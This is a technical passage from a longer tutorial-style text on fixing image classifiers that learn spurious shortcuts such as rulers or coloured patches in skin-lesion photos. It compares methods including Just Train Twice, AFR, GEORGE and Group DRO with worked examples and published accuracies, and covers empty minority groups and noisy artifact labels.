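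Zhu and colleagues infer the groups from a biased model's mistakes, but the same correction could use real artifact labels. They report higher average worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that train without such labels, while adjusting less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. They prove the correction is optimal for the mean error over groups, so, like reweighting, it does not directly target the worst group.

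For a dataset like the ruler example, DFR is a sensible first attempt because it can start from the existing classifier and takes only minutes. If accuracy remains low in a minority group, Group DRO on the last layer is the next quickest option. If neither works, the features may be the problem, and retraining the whole network makes more sense.

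## Up-weighting misclassified images when training images have no artifact labels

The methods described so far need artifact labels for the images they balance. Without those labels, the mistakes of an ordinary classifier can partly replace them. A classifier that treats a ruler as a sign of melanoma errs mostly on melanomas without a ruler and benign lesions with one. Up-weighting the images it misclassifies therefore gives more weight to these minority groups.

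### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this kind comes from *Just Train Twice* and has the same name, JTT for short. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model by ordinary training and stop after T epochs.
2. Collect the training images that this model misclassifies. They form the error set E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each image in E λ times and every other image once.
4. Train the final model on this new set by ordinary training.

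The final model minimizes

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i. With λ = 1 this is ordinary training. The first model has to stop early because a network that has memorized every training image leaves the error set empty. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA. Both also used the strong weight decay that suits Group DRO.

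### The error set in the ruler example

If the first model follows the rule "ruler means melanoma" exactly, its error set is exactly the 650 minority images. Real error sets also include other images that are hard to classify or labeled with the wrong diagnosis. To account for these, the last column below adds 3% of the other 9,350 images, about 280, spread evenly over the two large groups.

| Group | Images | Error set, ruler rule only | Error set with 3% other errors |
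|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 800 | 0 | 24 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Benign, ruler | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Benign, no ruler | 8,550 | 0 | 256 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 930 |

The minority share of the error set falls from 100% to 70%. Ordinary benign lesions now outnumber the melanomas without a ruler, although only 3% of them are in the set. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a general formula for the minority share:

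(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

Here ρ is the share of images in which the artifact indicates the right class, and ε is how often the model predicts a different class from the one the artifact indicates. With ρ = 0.935 and ε = 0.03, the result is 69%. It is slightly below 70% because, in the formula, the model also gets 3% of the minority images right.

Removing the link between ruler and class also depends on the number of copies, λ. With the clean error set, λ = 8.7 removes it, since 17% of images with a ruler and 17% of images without one then show a melanoma. With fewer copies, rulers are still associated with melanoma, and with more, they become associated with benign lesions. The diluted set needs λ = 11.5. If all 280 of its extra images have the wrong diagnosis, their share of the training set rises from 2.8% to 16%.

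### Results and what the error set contains

The next table gives the accuracies that *Just Train Twice* reports, in percent. The Group DRO models used artifact labels for all training examples.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, JTT | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
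| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 |

Across the four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of ordinary training, with the largest drop on CelebA.

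The researchers then used the true group labels to check the error sets' recall and precision. Recall is the share of the worst group that the error set contains, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
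| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Precision is low partly because the error set contains other groups on which the first model does badly. The published rates imply that the Waterbirds error set had about 257 images, including 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water and 136 waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on water make up more than half of the set, even though their background is not misleading. The researchers suggest that the first model missed so many waterbirds because they are the rarer class.

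These images still helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of JTT's gain therefore probably comes from balancing the classes. Replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group reduced accuracy only slightly, to 86.0%, so JTT depends more on roughly the right mixture of groups than on particular images.

Keeping the error set fixed also helped. Recomputing it every 10 epochs while training the final model gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when recomputing it every 50 epochs. A related method, CVaR DRO, trains at each step on the fraction of images with the highest current loss. It reached only 75.9%, and the images it emphasized kept shifting between groups.

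JTT still needs some artifact labels. When the researchers chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training on both datasets. They could reduce the labelled validation set for Waterbirds to 119 images without losing accuracy, but with half as many images, accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

Those 119 images came from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, and Delzer and Bender list JTT's evaluation among those that have unrealistically many minority images. In the ruler example, a tenth of the validation set would contain two melanomas without a ruler.

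### Weighting by confidence and refitting only the last layer

JTT treats a near miss and a confident mistake alike, and trains a whole network twice. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, avoid both with a method called AFR. They train a network to convergence on 80% of the training images, then refit its last layer on the other 20%. The weight of each held-out image is proportional to

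exp(−γ pᵢ) / n_y,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, n_y is the number of held-out images in that class, and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. The network doesn't need to stop early, because it has not seen the held-out images and so cannot have memorized them.

AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, doing better than JTT on all but CivilComments. It took 6% more time than ordinary training on average, while JTT took 205% more. JTT is slower partly because it copies images, and 100 copies of 257 images make the Waterbirds training set about six times as large. AFR also needs less tuning. It improved on ordinary training for every γ between 0 and 30 on Waterbirds, and five validation images with group labels were enough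 to get most of the gain.

However, AFR cannot always balance the groups. On CelebA, the second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst and receives too much of the weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, the same last layer reached 86%.

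The ruler example has a similar problem. Suppose the first model outputs the true frequencies, a 64% probability of melanoma with a ruler and 2.3% without. At γ = 3, melanomas without a ruler get 50% of the total weight and benign lesions with a ruler get 5%, which is about their maximum at any γ. A more confident model would give these benign lesions a lower probability of being benign, so they would get more weight.

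Stromberg and colleagues look for the minority with a simpler model. Their method, regularized annotation of domains (RAD), fits a linear classifier to the network's stored features with a strong ℓ1 penalty. On unbalanced data, the few features this penalty keeps tend to reflect the artifact. RAD marks the images this classifier gets wrong as the minority, then refits the last layer on all the images, giving the marked ones extra weight. RAD uses no artifact labels for fitting, so errors in such labels cannot affect the fit.

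The choice of penalty can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, this accuracy was 83.5% when the classifier used to find the minority group had an ℓ1 penalty and 68.4% when it had an ℓ2 penalty. On Waterbirds, the figures were 92.5% and 92.2%. The penalty probably made little difference on Waterbirds because the researchers refitted the last layer on validation images, in which the background does not predict the bird.

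### Inferring groups by splitting, comparing or clustering

Errors can also provide artifact labels for other methods. Garg and colleagues use them to build a tree in which, after a first round of training, they split each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. Each branch gets its own output, and the final classifier chooses the branch with the highest output and reports its class.

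The researchers use the accuracy of the worst inferred group to decide when to stop splitting, so they need no group labels even for validation. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, infer the artifact from differences between datasets. Their method, GIC, needs a comparison dataset in which the groups have different proportions, for instance images from a clinic with other habits in using rulers. It trains a classifier whose output a serves as the artifact label by minimizing

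H(y, a) − γ KL(P_train(y | a) ‖ P_comparison(y | a)).

The first term is small when a predicts the class y well in the training data. The KL divergence in the second term is large when the link between a and y differs between the two datasets. A true sign of melanoma would predict the class in both datasets, so the formula favours a cue such as the ruler, whose link with the class differs between them. If the clinics also use different cameras, the classifier may detect that difference instead.

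Han and Zou passed the inferred groups to several training methods, and Group DRO benefited least. With inferred groups, its worst-group accuracy was 80.2% on Waterbirds and 82.1% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 87.2% with true labels. Mixup, which blends images of the same class with different artifact labels, reached 86.3% and 89.4% with the inferred groups. In CelebA, GIC often labelled women with short hair as men, which put some blond women in the group "blond men". Such errors harm methods that balance groups by size, but they can help Mixup because the blends then combine more typical male and female features.

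Clustering needs no comparison dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues compared their heatmap clusters with those from GEORGE, an older method that clusters features from the network's second-to-last layer. With last-layer retraining, the heatmap clusters did only slightly better, scoring 92.5% against 91.7% on Waterbirds and 84.4% against 83.3% on CelebA.

The difference was much larger on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues to the type of car. When both cues were unusual, accuracy was 69.0 points below the mean with ordinary training, 63.4 with GEORGE and 30.7 with heatmaps. Retraining with true labels for the background alone gave a gap of 33.2 points. It also made the model rely more on the object, as the gap for images where only the object was unusual rose from 14.2 to 29.2 points. Correcting for rulers alone could likewise make a skin classifier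 rely more on ink.

### Pretrained vision-language models

Models pretrained on images and text offer another way to find the minority, because they can represent the names of the classes. Zhu and colleagues use this in Project-Probe-Aggregate, whose final training step the previous section described. They start with CLIP, a widely used model that turns pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. The rows of a matrix Z hold the numbers for phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". Multiplying an image's features by

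Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

removes the part that matches these phrases. A linear classifier trained on the rest has less information about the bird and so relies more on the background. Its errors then indicate the minority groups.

On Waterbirds, the error set found this way had 44.3% precision for the worst group, compared with 24.1% for JTT on the same CLIP model, at about equal recall. Better groups led to better classifiers. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 70.0% without the removal step, 91.1% with it, and 91.5% with true group labels.

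With a larger version of CLIP on CelebA, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%, slightly above Group DRO's 88.3%, compared with 75.6% for JTT, 70.0% for AFR and 28.3% for ordinary training of the last layer. On Waterbirds, Group DRO was still better, with 90.8% against 87.2%. For skin images, the removal step would probably work only if the model's representation of the word "melanoma" matches what melanomas look like.

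### When errors are a poor guide

The rationale for all these methods fails when the artifact is a weak cue, because the first model's errors are then mostly images that are simply hard. On MultiNLI, the worst group was only about twice as common in JTT's error set as in the training data, and JTT closed only half of the gap to Group DRO. In the ruler example, suppose 12% of the images in the two large groups were in the error set. Melanomas would then make up 18% of the error set's images with a ruler and 16% of those without. Because rulers would be associated with melanoma within the error set too, no number of copies could remove the association. This is a concern for skin images, where the correlations that Bissoto and colleagues measured were modest.

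JTT did worse than ordinary training when Garg and colleagues applied it to ISIC skin images, in which coloured patches appear mostly on benign lesions. Its AUC was 0.892, compared with 0.957 for ordinary training. On lesions without a patch, it was 0.862, compared with 0.922. Their own method scored 0.959 overall and 0.924 on lesions without a patch, hardly better than ordinary training. They also warn that errors do not isolate the minority group if that group's features are easy to learn, and that severe class imbalance makes this problem worse.

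Stopping the first model's training at the wrong time also makes the error set less useful. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. If training in the ruler example stopped so early that the first model classified every lesion as benign, the error set would be all 1,000 melanomas, 800 of them with a ruler. Repeating them would balance the classes but leave the ruler as informative as before.

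Wrong class labels are harder to deal with, since a mislabelled image counts as misclassified even when the model is right. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested this on Waterbirds. With 30% of the class labels wrong, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9%, barely above chance. Group DRO's fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, so true artifact labels do not protect against this problem. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) cites earlier work reporting that smaller amounts of noise can also seriously harm methods that train in two stages, and adds that a standard loss correction for wrong class labels does not help them.

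Developers can reduce the problem by having an expert inspect the error set before the second round of training. In the ruler example, this means checking 930 images instead of 10,000. The expert can correct wrong diagnoses and record which images have a ruler. If the first model based its predictions on the ruler, the expert will find nearly all the minority images this way, and developers can then use the methods that need artifact labels.

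## Empty and near-empty groups

Every correction method described so far needs some images in which the artifact points to the wrong class. Some collections contain few or no such images. The best-studied case is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), where many benign lesions, but no cancers, have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them.

### Coloured patches in the ISIC archive

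Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 images from the archive, 19,372 of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. In a similar download, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), found a patch in 48% of the benign images. Combining the two gives approximate group sizes:

| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Benign, patch | about 9,300 |
| Benign, no patch | about 10,100 |
| Malignant, no patch | 2,282 |
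| Malignant, patch | 0 |

Studies of this dataset therefore usually work with three groups and treat all cancers as one.

Sohoni and colleagues observed that a benign image has a patch if and only if it belongs to SONIC, one of the collections in the archive, so any other peculiarity of SONIC images is correlated with the patch. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that these images consistently have a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch. High accuracy on benign lesions with a patch is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on the patch.

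### Why Group DRO cannot penalize "patch means benign"

The rule "patch means benign" fails only on cancers with a patch. If the training set has no such images, that group has no average loss, and its group adjustment C/√n_g is undefined because n_g is zero. In practice the empty group drops out, and training minimizes the largest average loss among the other three groups.

Suppose one model uses only the lesion and has a loss of 0.40 in every group. A second model does the same when there is no patch, but gives every lesion with a patch a 99% probability of being benign.

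| | Lesion only | Lesion plus patch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Benign, no patch | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Malignant, no patch | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average over all images | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Worst group | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training clearly favours the model with the patch rule. The two models score equally under Group DRO, which therefore removes the incentive to learn the rule but does not penalize it. The model with the patch rule would have a loss of 4.6 on a cancer with a patch, but the training set contains no such image. Different group weights or stronger regularization cannot supply this missing information.

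The simpler methods have the same problem with empty groups. Reweighting would divide by a group size of zero, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images. Up-weighting misclassified images does not help either, because a classifier that follows the patch rule makes no mistakes on the patched training images.

Group DRO can still shift weight to the images without patches. With the second model's losses, equal starting weights and a group step size of 0.001, the weight of the patched benign lesions would fall from 0.33 to about 0.07 after 5,000 updates, and the weights of the other two groups would rise to about 0.47 each. In ordinary training, patched images make up 43% of the data and cancers 11%.

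This shift involves a second effect of the patches. About 18% of the images without a patch show cancer, compared with 11% of all images, so the absence of a patch is weak evidence of cancer. A classifier that uses this evidence will raise too many false alarms at a clinic where nobody uses patches. This error appears on benign lesions without a patch, and the training set has about 10,100 of them.

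### Results with three groups

Sohoni and colleagues tested whether Group DRO could work without patch labels. Their method, GEORGE, clusters a trained network's features separately within each class and chooses the number of clusters automatically. It then trains a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

In every run, the clustering produced one cluster in which at least 99% of the images were benign lesions without a patch. This cluster contained at least 60% of all such lesions. The rest were often in a second cluster, and the two together matched the true subgroup almost perfectly. In 60% of the runs, the two clusters also differed medically. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77% of the lesions in one and under 7% of those in the other.

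For the final training step, Sohoni and colleagues changed the Group DRO objective. There are so few cancers that ordinary training classified the benign images almost perfectly and did much worse on the malignant ones. The group with the highest loss would therefore say little about how well the model separates each benign subgroup from the cancers. They paired each benign subgroup c with all the cancers and minimized the largest of the losses

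(1 / (n_c + n_mal)) × (sum of the losses on subgroup c and on all cancers),

where n_c is the number of images in the subgroup and n_mal is the number of cancers. This does not solve the problem of the empty group. A network can separate the patched benign lesions from the cancers perfectly by looking for the patch, so the other pair usually determines the worst case.

The next table gives the AUC for separating benign lesions from cancers.

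| Benign lesions included | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO, true subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a patch | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| Without a patch, biopsy needed | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| All | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.934 |

Neither version of Group DRO improved the result for lesions without a patch. GEORGE's gain of 0.009 on lesions that needed a biopsy is about as large as the variation between runs.

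The overall AUC fell by about 0.02, and almost all of the loss appears to have come from benign lesions with a patch. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for benign lesions with and without a patch, weighted by their numbers. With a patch share of 48%, the AUC for patched lesions must have been about 0.995 with ordinary training and 0.95 with Group DRO. This drop would be expected if the network relied less on the patch, but also if training gave less weight to a group that was never the worst.

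Heo and colleagues measured accuracy in each group. They trained a small network from scratch three times with each method. The table gives mean accuracies in percent, with standard deviations for the worst group.

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Mean of groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 66.6 | 58.5 ± 10.7 |
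| Mask-based training | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |

The worst-group figure for Group DRO is lower than any of its three group means because the worst group differed between runs. Group DRO raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by 16.5 points, as expected from the shift in weights. However, the share of cancers it detected fell by 15.5 points, and its accuracy on patched benign lesions fell by a third. Worst-group accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is much less than the variation between runs.

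The mask-based method needs more information than Group DRO, namely a mask m that marks the patch pixels in each image. It minimizes

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y),

where f(x) is the network's output for image x, y is the correct class and ε is a change of limited size to each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means that the change applies only to pixels inside the mask. The network thus learns to give the right answer even when the patch changes in the most harmful way. The version in the table also penalizes the gradient of the output with respect to the patch pixels. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the masks make the comparison unfair to Group DRO. They also argue that methods based on groups assume enough examples of each group, which may be unrealistic in medicine.

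Neither study could test cancers with a patch, the group where the patch rule would do the most harm. Heo and colleagues came closest by painting over the patches in benign images with an average colour. A benign lesion should still look benign without its patch. In networks trained with the masks but without the gradient penalty, however, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2%. When that training used guaranteed bounds on the effect of each change, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. Both kinds of network therefore depended on the patch to some extent. Results varied widely between runs, and Heo and colleagues do not report this test for Group DRO.

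In the experiment by Le and colleagues described earlier, the uncorrected network recognised cancers with a pasted patch about as often as cancers without one. An empty group therefore does not always lead to failure, although a network may react differently to real patches.

### Eight images per minority group

A group with a few images at least has a loss that Group DRO can use. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested how much this helps in datasets with 800 training images, of which only eight belonged to each minority group. They built two versions of most datasets. In the watermark task, where the classifier has to recognise smiling faces, the training groups were:

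| Group | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, faint watermark | 392 | 200 |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 8 | 200 |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 8 | 392 |
| Smiling, bold watermark | 392 | 8 |

For each dataset, one ResNet-18, a small image network, was trained from random starting parameters. The version with the highest average validation accuracy was kept, so it had usually learned the shortcut. Each correction method started from this network. Group DRO adjusted all its layers, mostly with a weight decay of 0.1, and often ran for several hundred epochs. Last-layer retraining used eight training images from each group, 32 in all.

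The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent with true artifact labels. The last column gives results for a method that adds generated images. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

| Task and misleading feature | Before correction | Last layer | Group DRO | Added images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
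| Squares, background brightness, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, watermark, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, watermark, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair, gender, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond hair, gender, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, colour cast, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, colour cast, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
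| Follicles, size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine tasks, from an average of 22% to 48%. Last-layer retraining reached an average of 36%. A classifier that is wrong on half of its worst group would still be useless for diagnosis. Neither method was reliable on the watermark, the feature most like a real artifact. Group DRO failed on the symmetric version and last-layer retraining on the asymmetric one.

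One of the two main reasons Delzer and Bender give for the weak results is that the starting network had often memorized the minority images, so their loss was already close to zero. With the usual loss, an image's influence on the parameters is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. With four equally weighted groups, Group DRO can raise a group's weight at most fourfold, which cannot make up for a 500-fold drop.

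This explanation fits last-layer retraining on the asymmetric watermark task. The starting network already classified every training image correctly, and retraining hardly changed the result. Group DRO did better, perhaps because it could adjust every layer and because its strong weight decay shrank the parameters, which raises the losses again.

It does not fit the symmetric version. The starting network there classified only one of the eight images in its worst training group correctly, so both methods started with large losses on that group. Last-layer retraining improved the result, but Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

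The other reason, that eight images cannot represent a whole group, more plausibly explains this failure. If 20% of the people in a group wear glasses, there is a 17% chance that none of the eight images shows someone wearing them. A network whose layers are all trainable can also memorize eight faces without learning to recognize a smile. Chance may also have contributed, because each result comes from a single starting network and the researchers chose the final model using only two validation images per minority group.

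The follicle results support both reasons, although the test set had only about 150 images. The smallest group had 93 training images, the starting network still misclassified 18% of the images used for retraining, and both methods gained about 20 points.

No fixed number of images makes a group large enough. Group DRO did much better on Waterbirds, where the smallest group is also small, but that network had been pretrained on other photographs. Delzer and Bender trained their networks from scratch on 800 images, or about 1,200 for the follicles. They also applied Group DRO only after ordinary training, and they retrained the last layer on images already used to train the network, which is known to make last-layer retraining less effective. Their results therefore show how hard it is to repair an existing network with very little data. A pretrained network trained with Group DRO from the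 start might do better.

### Changes within a small group

Group DRO assumes that the images in each group are representative of that group, which is doubtful when a group has only eight images. The October 2025 method of Jo and colleagues, described earlier, allows for this by giving smaller groups a wider margin for shifts in their images' features. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so in the symmetric watermark task it would be √(392/8) = 7 times as wide for a minority group as for a majority group.

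Jo and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images have to move in the network's feature space. A shifted group can therefore include images that nobody has photographed, whereas many common measures of the difference between distributions would only allow the method to reweight the eight existing images. The distance between images of different classes is infinite, so a smiling face cannot turn into an unsmiling one.

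This method can make better use of a small group, but it excludes groups with no training images, for which the margin is undefined. It also allows only limited shifts around the existing images. If a group has only eight faces, all of young people, small shifts in the features may not cover older faces.

### Options for missing images

Collecting the missing images is the best option because no other option also provides a realistic test. A clinic could photograph every suspicious lesion both with and without a patch, then sort the images once the diagnosis is known. If 10.5% of the lesions are malignant, as in the ISIC data, the clinic would need to photograph about 475 lesions to get 50 cancers, which is enough for the 11-point margin of error mentioned earlier.

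When only a few images are available, they are most useful in the test set. A classifier that recognises only half of all cancers with a patch has a 2% chance of recognising 15 or more out of 20, so even 20 images can expose a serious failure. The images should come from several clinics, because otherwise the new group may have its own peculiarities, as the SONIC images do.

Merging groups is quick and makes training more stable. If Group DRO draws 32 images per batch from a group of eight, each image appears about four times per batch. Combining two ruler designs, for example, would reduce this repetition. But merging can also hide the shortage of images. If developers combined three cancers with a patch and 2,282 without one, the three would make up 0.13% of the group's images and have almost no effect on its loss. Merging patches and rulers into "any artifact" could fill the empty group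 with cancers that have a ruler, but the network would learn nothing about patches from them.

Dropping the artifact images of one class removes the correlation. Rieger and colleagues tested this by training a pretrained network without the patched benign images. They compared this approach with training on all images and with their own method, CDEP, which penalizes the network for giving importance to the patch. The F1 score in the table combines the share of cancers found and the share of cancer predictions that are correct.

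| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Patched images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Discarding over 40% of the training images did not reduce performance and may have improved it slightly. Although the network saw no patches in training, its AUC was higher on all images than on those without patches. With a patch share of 48%, this implies an AUC of about 0.98 for separating patched benign lesions from cancers. These lesions must therefore be easy to recognise for some reason other than a learned link between patch and class, possibly their smaller scale. It is unknown how this network would classify a cancer with a patch.

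CDEP did slightly better, and it keeps all the images. Like the method of Heo and colleagues, it needs a mask of each patch. Rieger and colleagues produced the masks automatically by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from typical white skin. This rule would need changes for darker skin.

Another approach needs artifact labels but no masks. Delzer and Bender tested a method called RR-ClArC, which looks for a direction v in the network's internal features that separates images with the artifact from images without it. Both kinds can come from the same class, so the benign ISIC images would be enough. The method then fine-tunes the network with the added penalty

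λ (∇f(a) · v)²,

where a stands for the features of an image and ∇f(a) · v measures how strongly the output f reacts to a change along v. On the watermark tasks it reached worst-group accuracies of 32.6% and 65.4%, a better result than Group DRO's on both. In the ISIC data, v would probably also capture other peculiarities of the SONIC images.

Synthetic images can fill the empty group. The simplest way to make them is to paste patches onto lesion images of both classes, as recommended earlier. This takes little effort and suits artifacts that lie beside the lesion, but it does not reproduce the other differences between SONIC and the rest of the archive.

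Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method in the last column of Delzer and Bender's results, generates the images from the classifier's own mistakes:

1. Train an image generator on the biased dataset.
2. Use it to change each image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer.
3. Ask a teacher, normally a human expert, whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with its original class. Otherwise discard it.
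5. Fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

If a bolder watermark makes the classifier call an unsmiling face "smiling", the teacher still labels the image "not smiling". The new image then belongs to the group "not smiling, bold watermark", which had only eight images in the symmetric version. The method raised worst-group accuracy to 51.2% and 84.4% on the two watermark tasks. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier work had shown that it can help even when the minority groups are empty, where neither Group DRO nor last-layer retraining can be applied.

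The comparison favours this method because the teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the same data. A human expert would have had to judge 4,000 generated images for each dataset of 1,000 training and validation images. The method also failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging whether a generated tissue image is realistic takes specialist knowledge.

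The last option is to restrict the classifier's use. A clinic can ask staff to remove any patch before taking the photograph, and have a doctor assess any image that still shows one. This adds little work if patches are rare, and it works even if nobody knows how patches affect the classifier. It is less practical for rulers or hair, which appear in many images, and it depends on a person or a program detecting the artifact every time. Developers can lift the restriction once they have tested the classifier on enough real cancers with patches.

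## Training with noisy or incomplete artifact labels

Artifact labels can fail in four ways. Some are wrong at random, for instance because an annotator clicked the wrong button. Others are wrong for a reason visible in the image, as when an annotator overlooks a faint ruler. Many datasets have artifact labels for only some of their images. Some types of artifact may also not be labelled at all, and even perfect ruler labels don't show which images contain ink.

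### Random errors

As calculated earlier, if 5% of the ruler labels in the invented dataset are wrong, half of the 855 images labeled "benign, ruler" have no ruler, while 83% of those labeled "melanoma, no ruler" are labeled correctly.

Reweighting and subsampling give each labelled group a quarter of the total weight, so these errors carry over into the training mixture. The table shows the true shares of the two minority groups after balancing. Its last column gives the weighted share of melanomas among images that really have a ruler.

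| Wrong ruler labels | Melanoma, no ruler | Benign, ruler | Melanomas among images with a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 13% | 70% |
| 10% | 18% | 8% | 80% |
| 20% | 14% | 5% | 89% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 94% |

If even 5% of the artifact labels are wrong, a ruler becomes a useful predictor of melanoma again. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so the result is the same as balancing only the classes.

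Group DRO could offset some of this by raising a group's weight above a quarter. However, the label errors also lower the measured loss of the half-and-half group. The model that detects only rulers has a loss of 1.02 on benign lesions with a ruler and 0.02 on those without, so its measured loss in this group is only 0.52. Even if Group DRO moved all the weight of the benign class to this group, only half of that weight would fall on images with a ruler, or a third if 10% of the labels were wrong.

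### A theorem about reweighting and subsampling

Stromberg and colleagues proved how random errors affect the two simple balancing methods. With unlimited data, where the two methods are equivalent, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as the error rate p rises, and at p = 50% it equals that of ordinary training. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every artifact label flips with the same probability, whatever the image looks like.
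- The two classes are equally common, and so are the two minority groups.
- The features in each group have a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, with the same spread in every group.
- The artifact shifts the features equally in both classes, in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes.
- The classifier is linear, and training minimizes the squared error.

The proof shows that balancing with wrong labels is equivalent to ordinary training on a dataset with a different share of minority images. Suppose each minority group makes up a share π of the data. The share of images that carry its label is then π_p = (1 − p)π + p(½ − π), and the group's true share after balancing is

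(1 − p)π / (4π_p) + pπ / (4(½ − π_p)).

The first term counts minority images with the right label, and the second counts those assigned to a majority group. For π = 2% and p = 5%, π_p is 4.3%, and each minority group has a true share of 11% instead of 25%.

The worst-group accuracy follows from this true share, here called s:

Φ[(d² − ca²) / (2√(d² + c²a²))], where c = (1 − 4s) / (1 + 2s(1 − 2s)a²).

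Here d is the distance between the two classes and a is the distance between images with and without the artifact, both relative to the spread within a group. For Gaussian features, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number c measures how much the classifier relies on the artifact, and it is zero when s is 25%. With d = 2, a = 3 and minority groups of 2% each, the formula gives:

| Wrong artifact labels | True share of each minority group | Worst-group accuracy |
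|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 84% |
| 5% | 11% | 69% |
| 10% | 7% | 58% |
| 20% | 4% | 45% |
| 50% | 2% | 35% |

In this example, mislabeling 5% of the examples removes almost a third of the gain from balancing. The theorem does not cover Group DRO, and its result for useless labels assumes that the classes are equally common. When they are not, as in the ruler example, balancing with useless labels still balances the classes, which can be much better than ordinary training.

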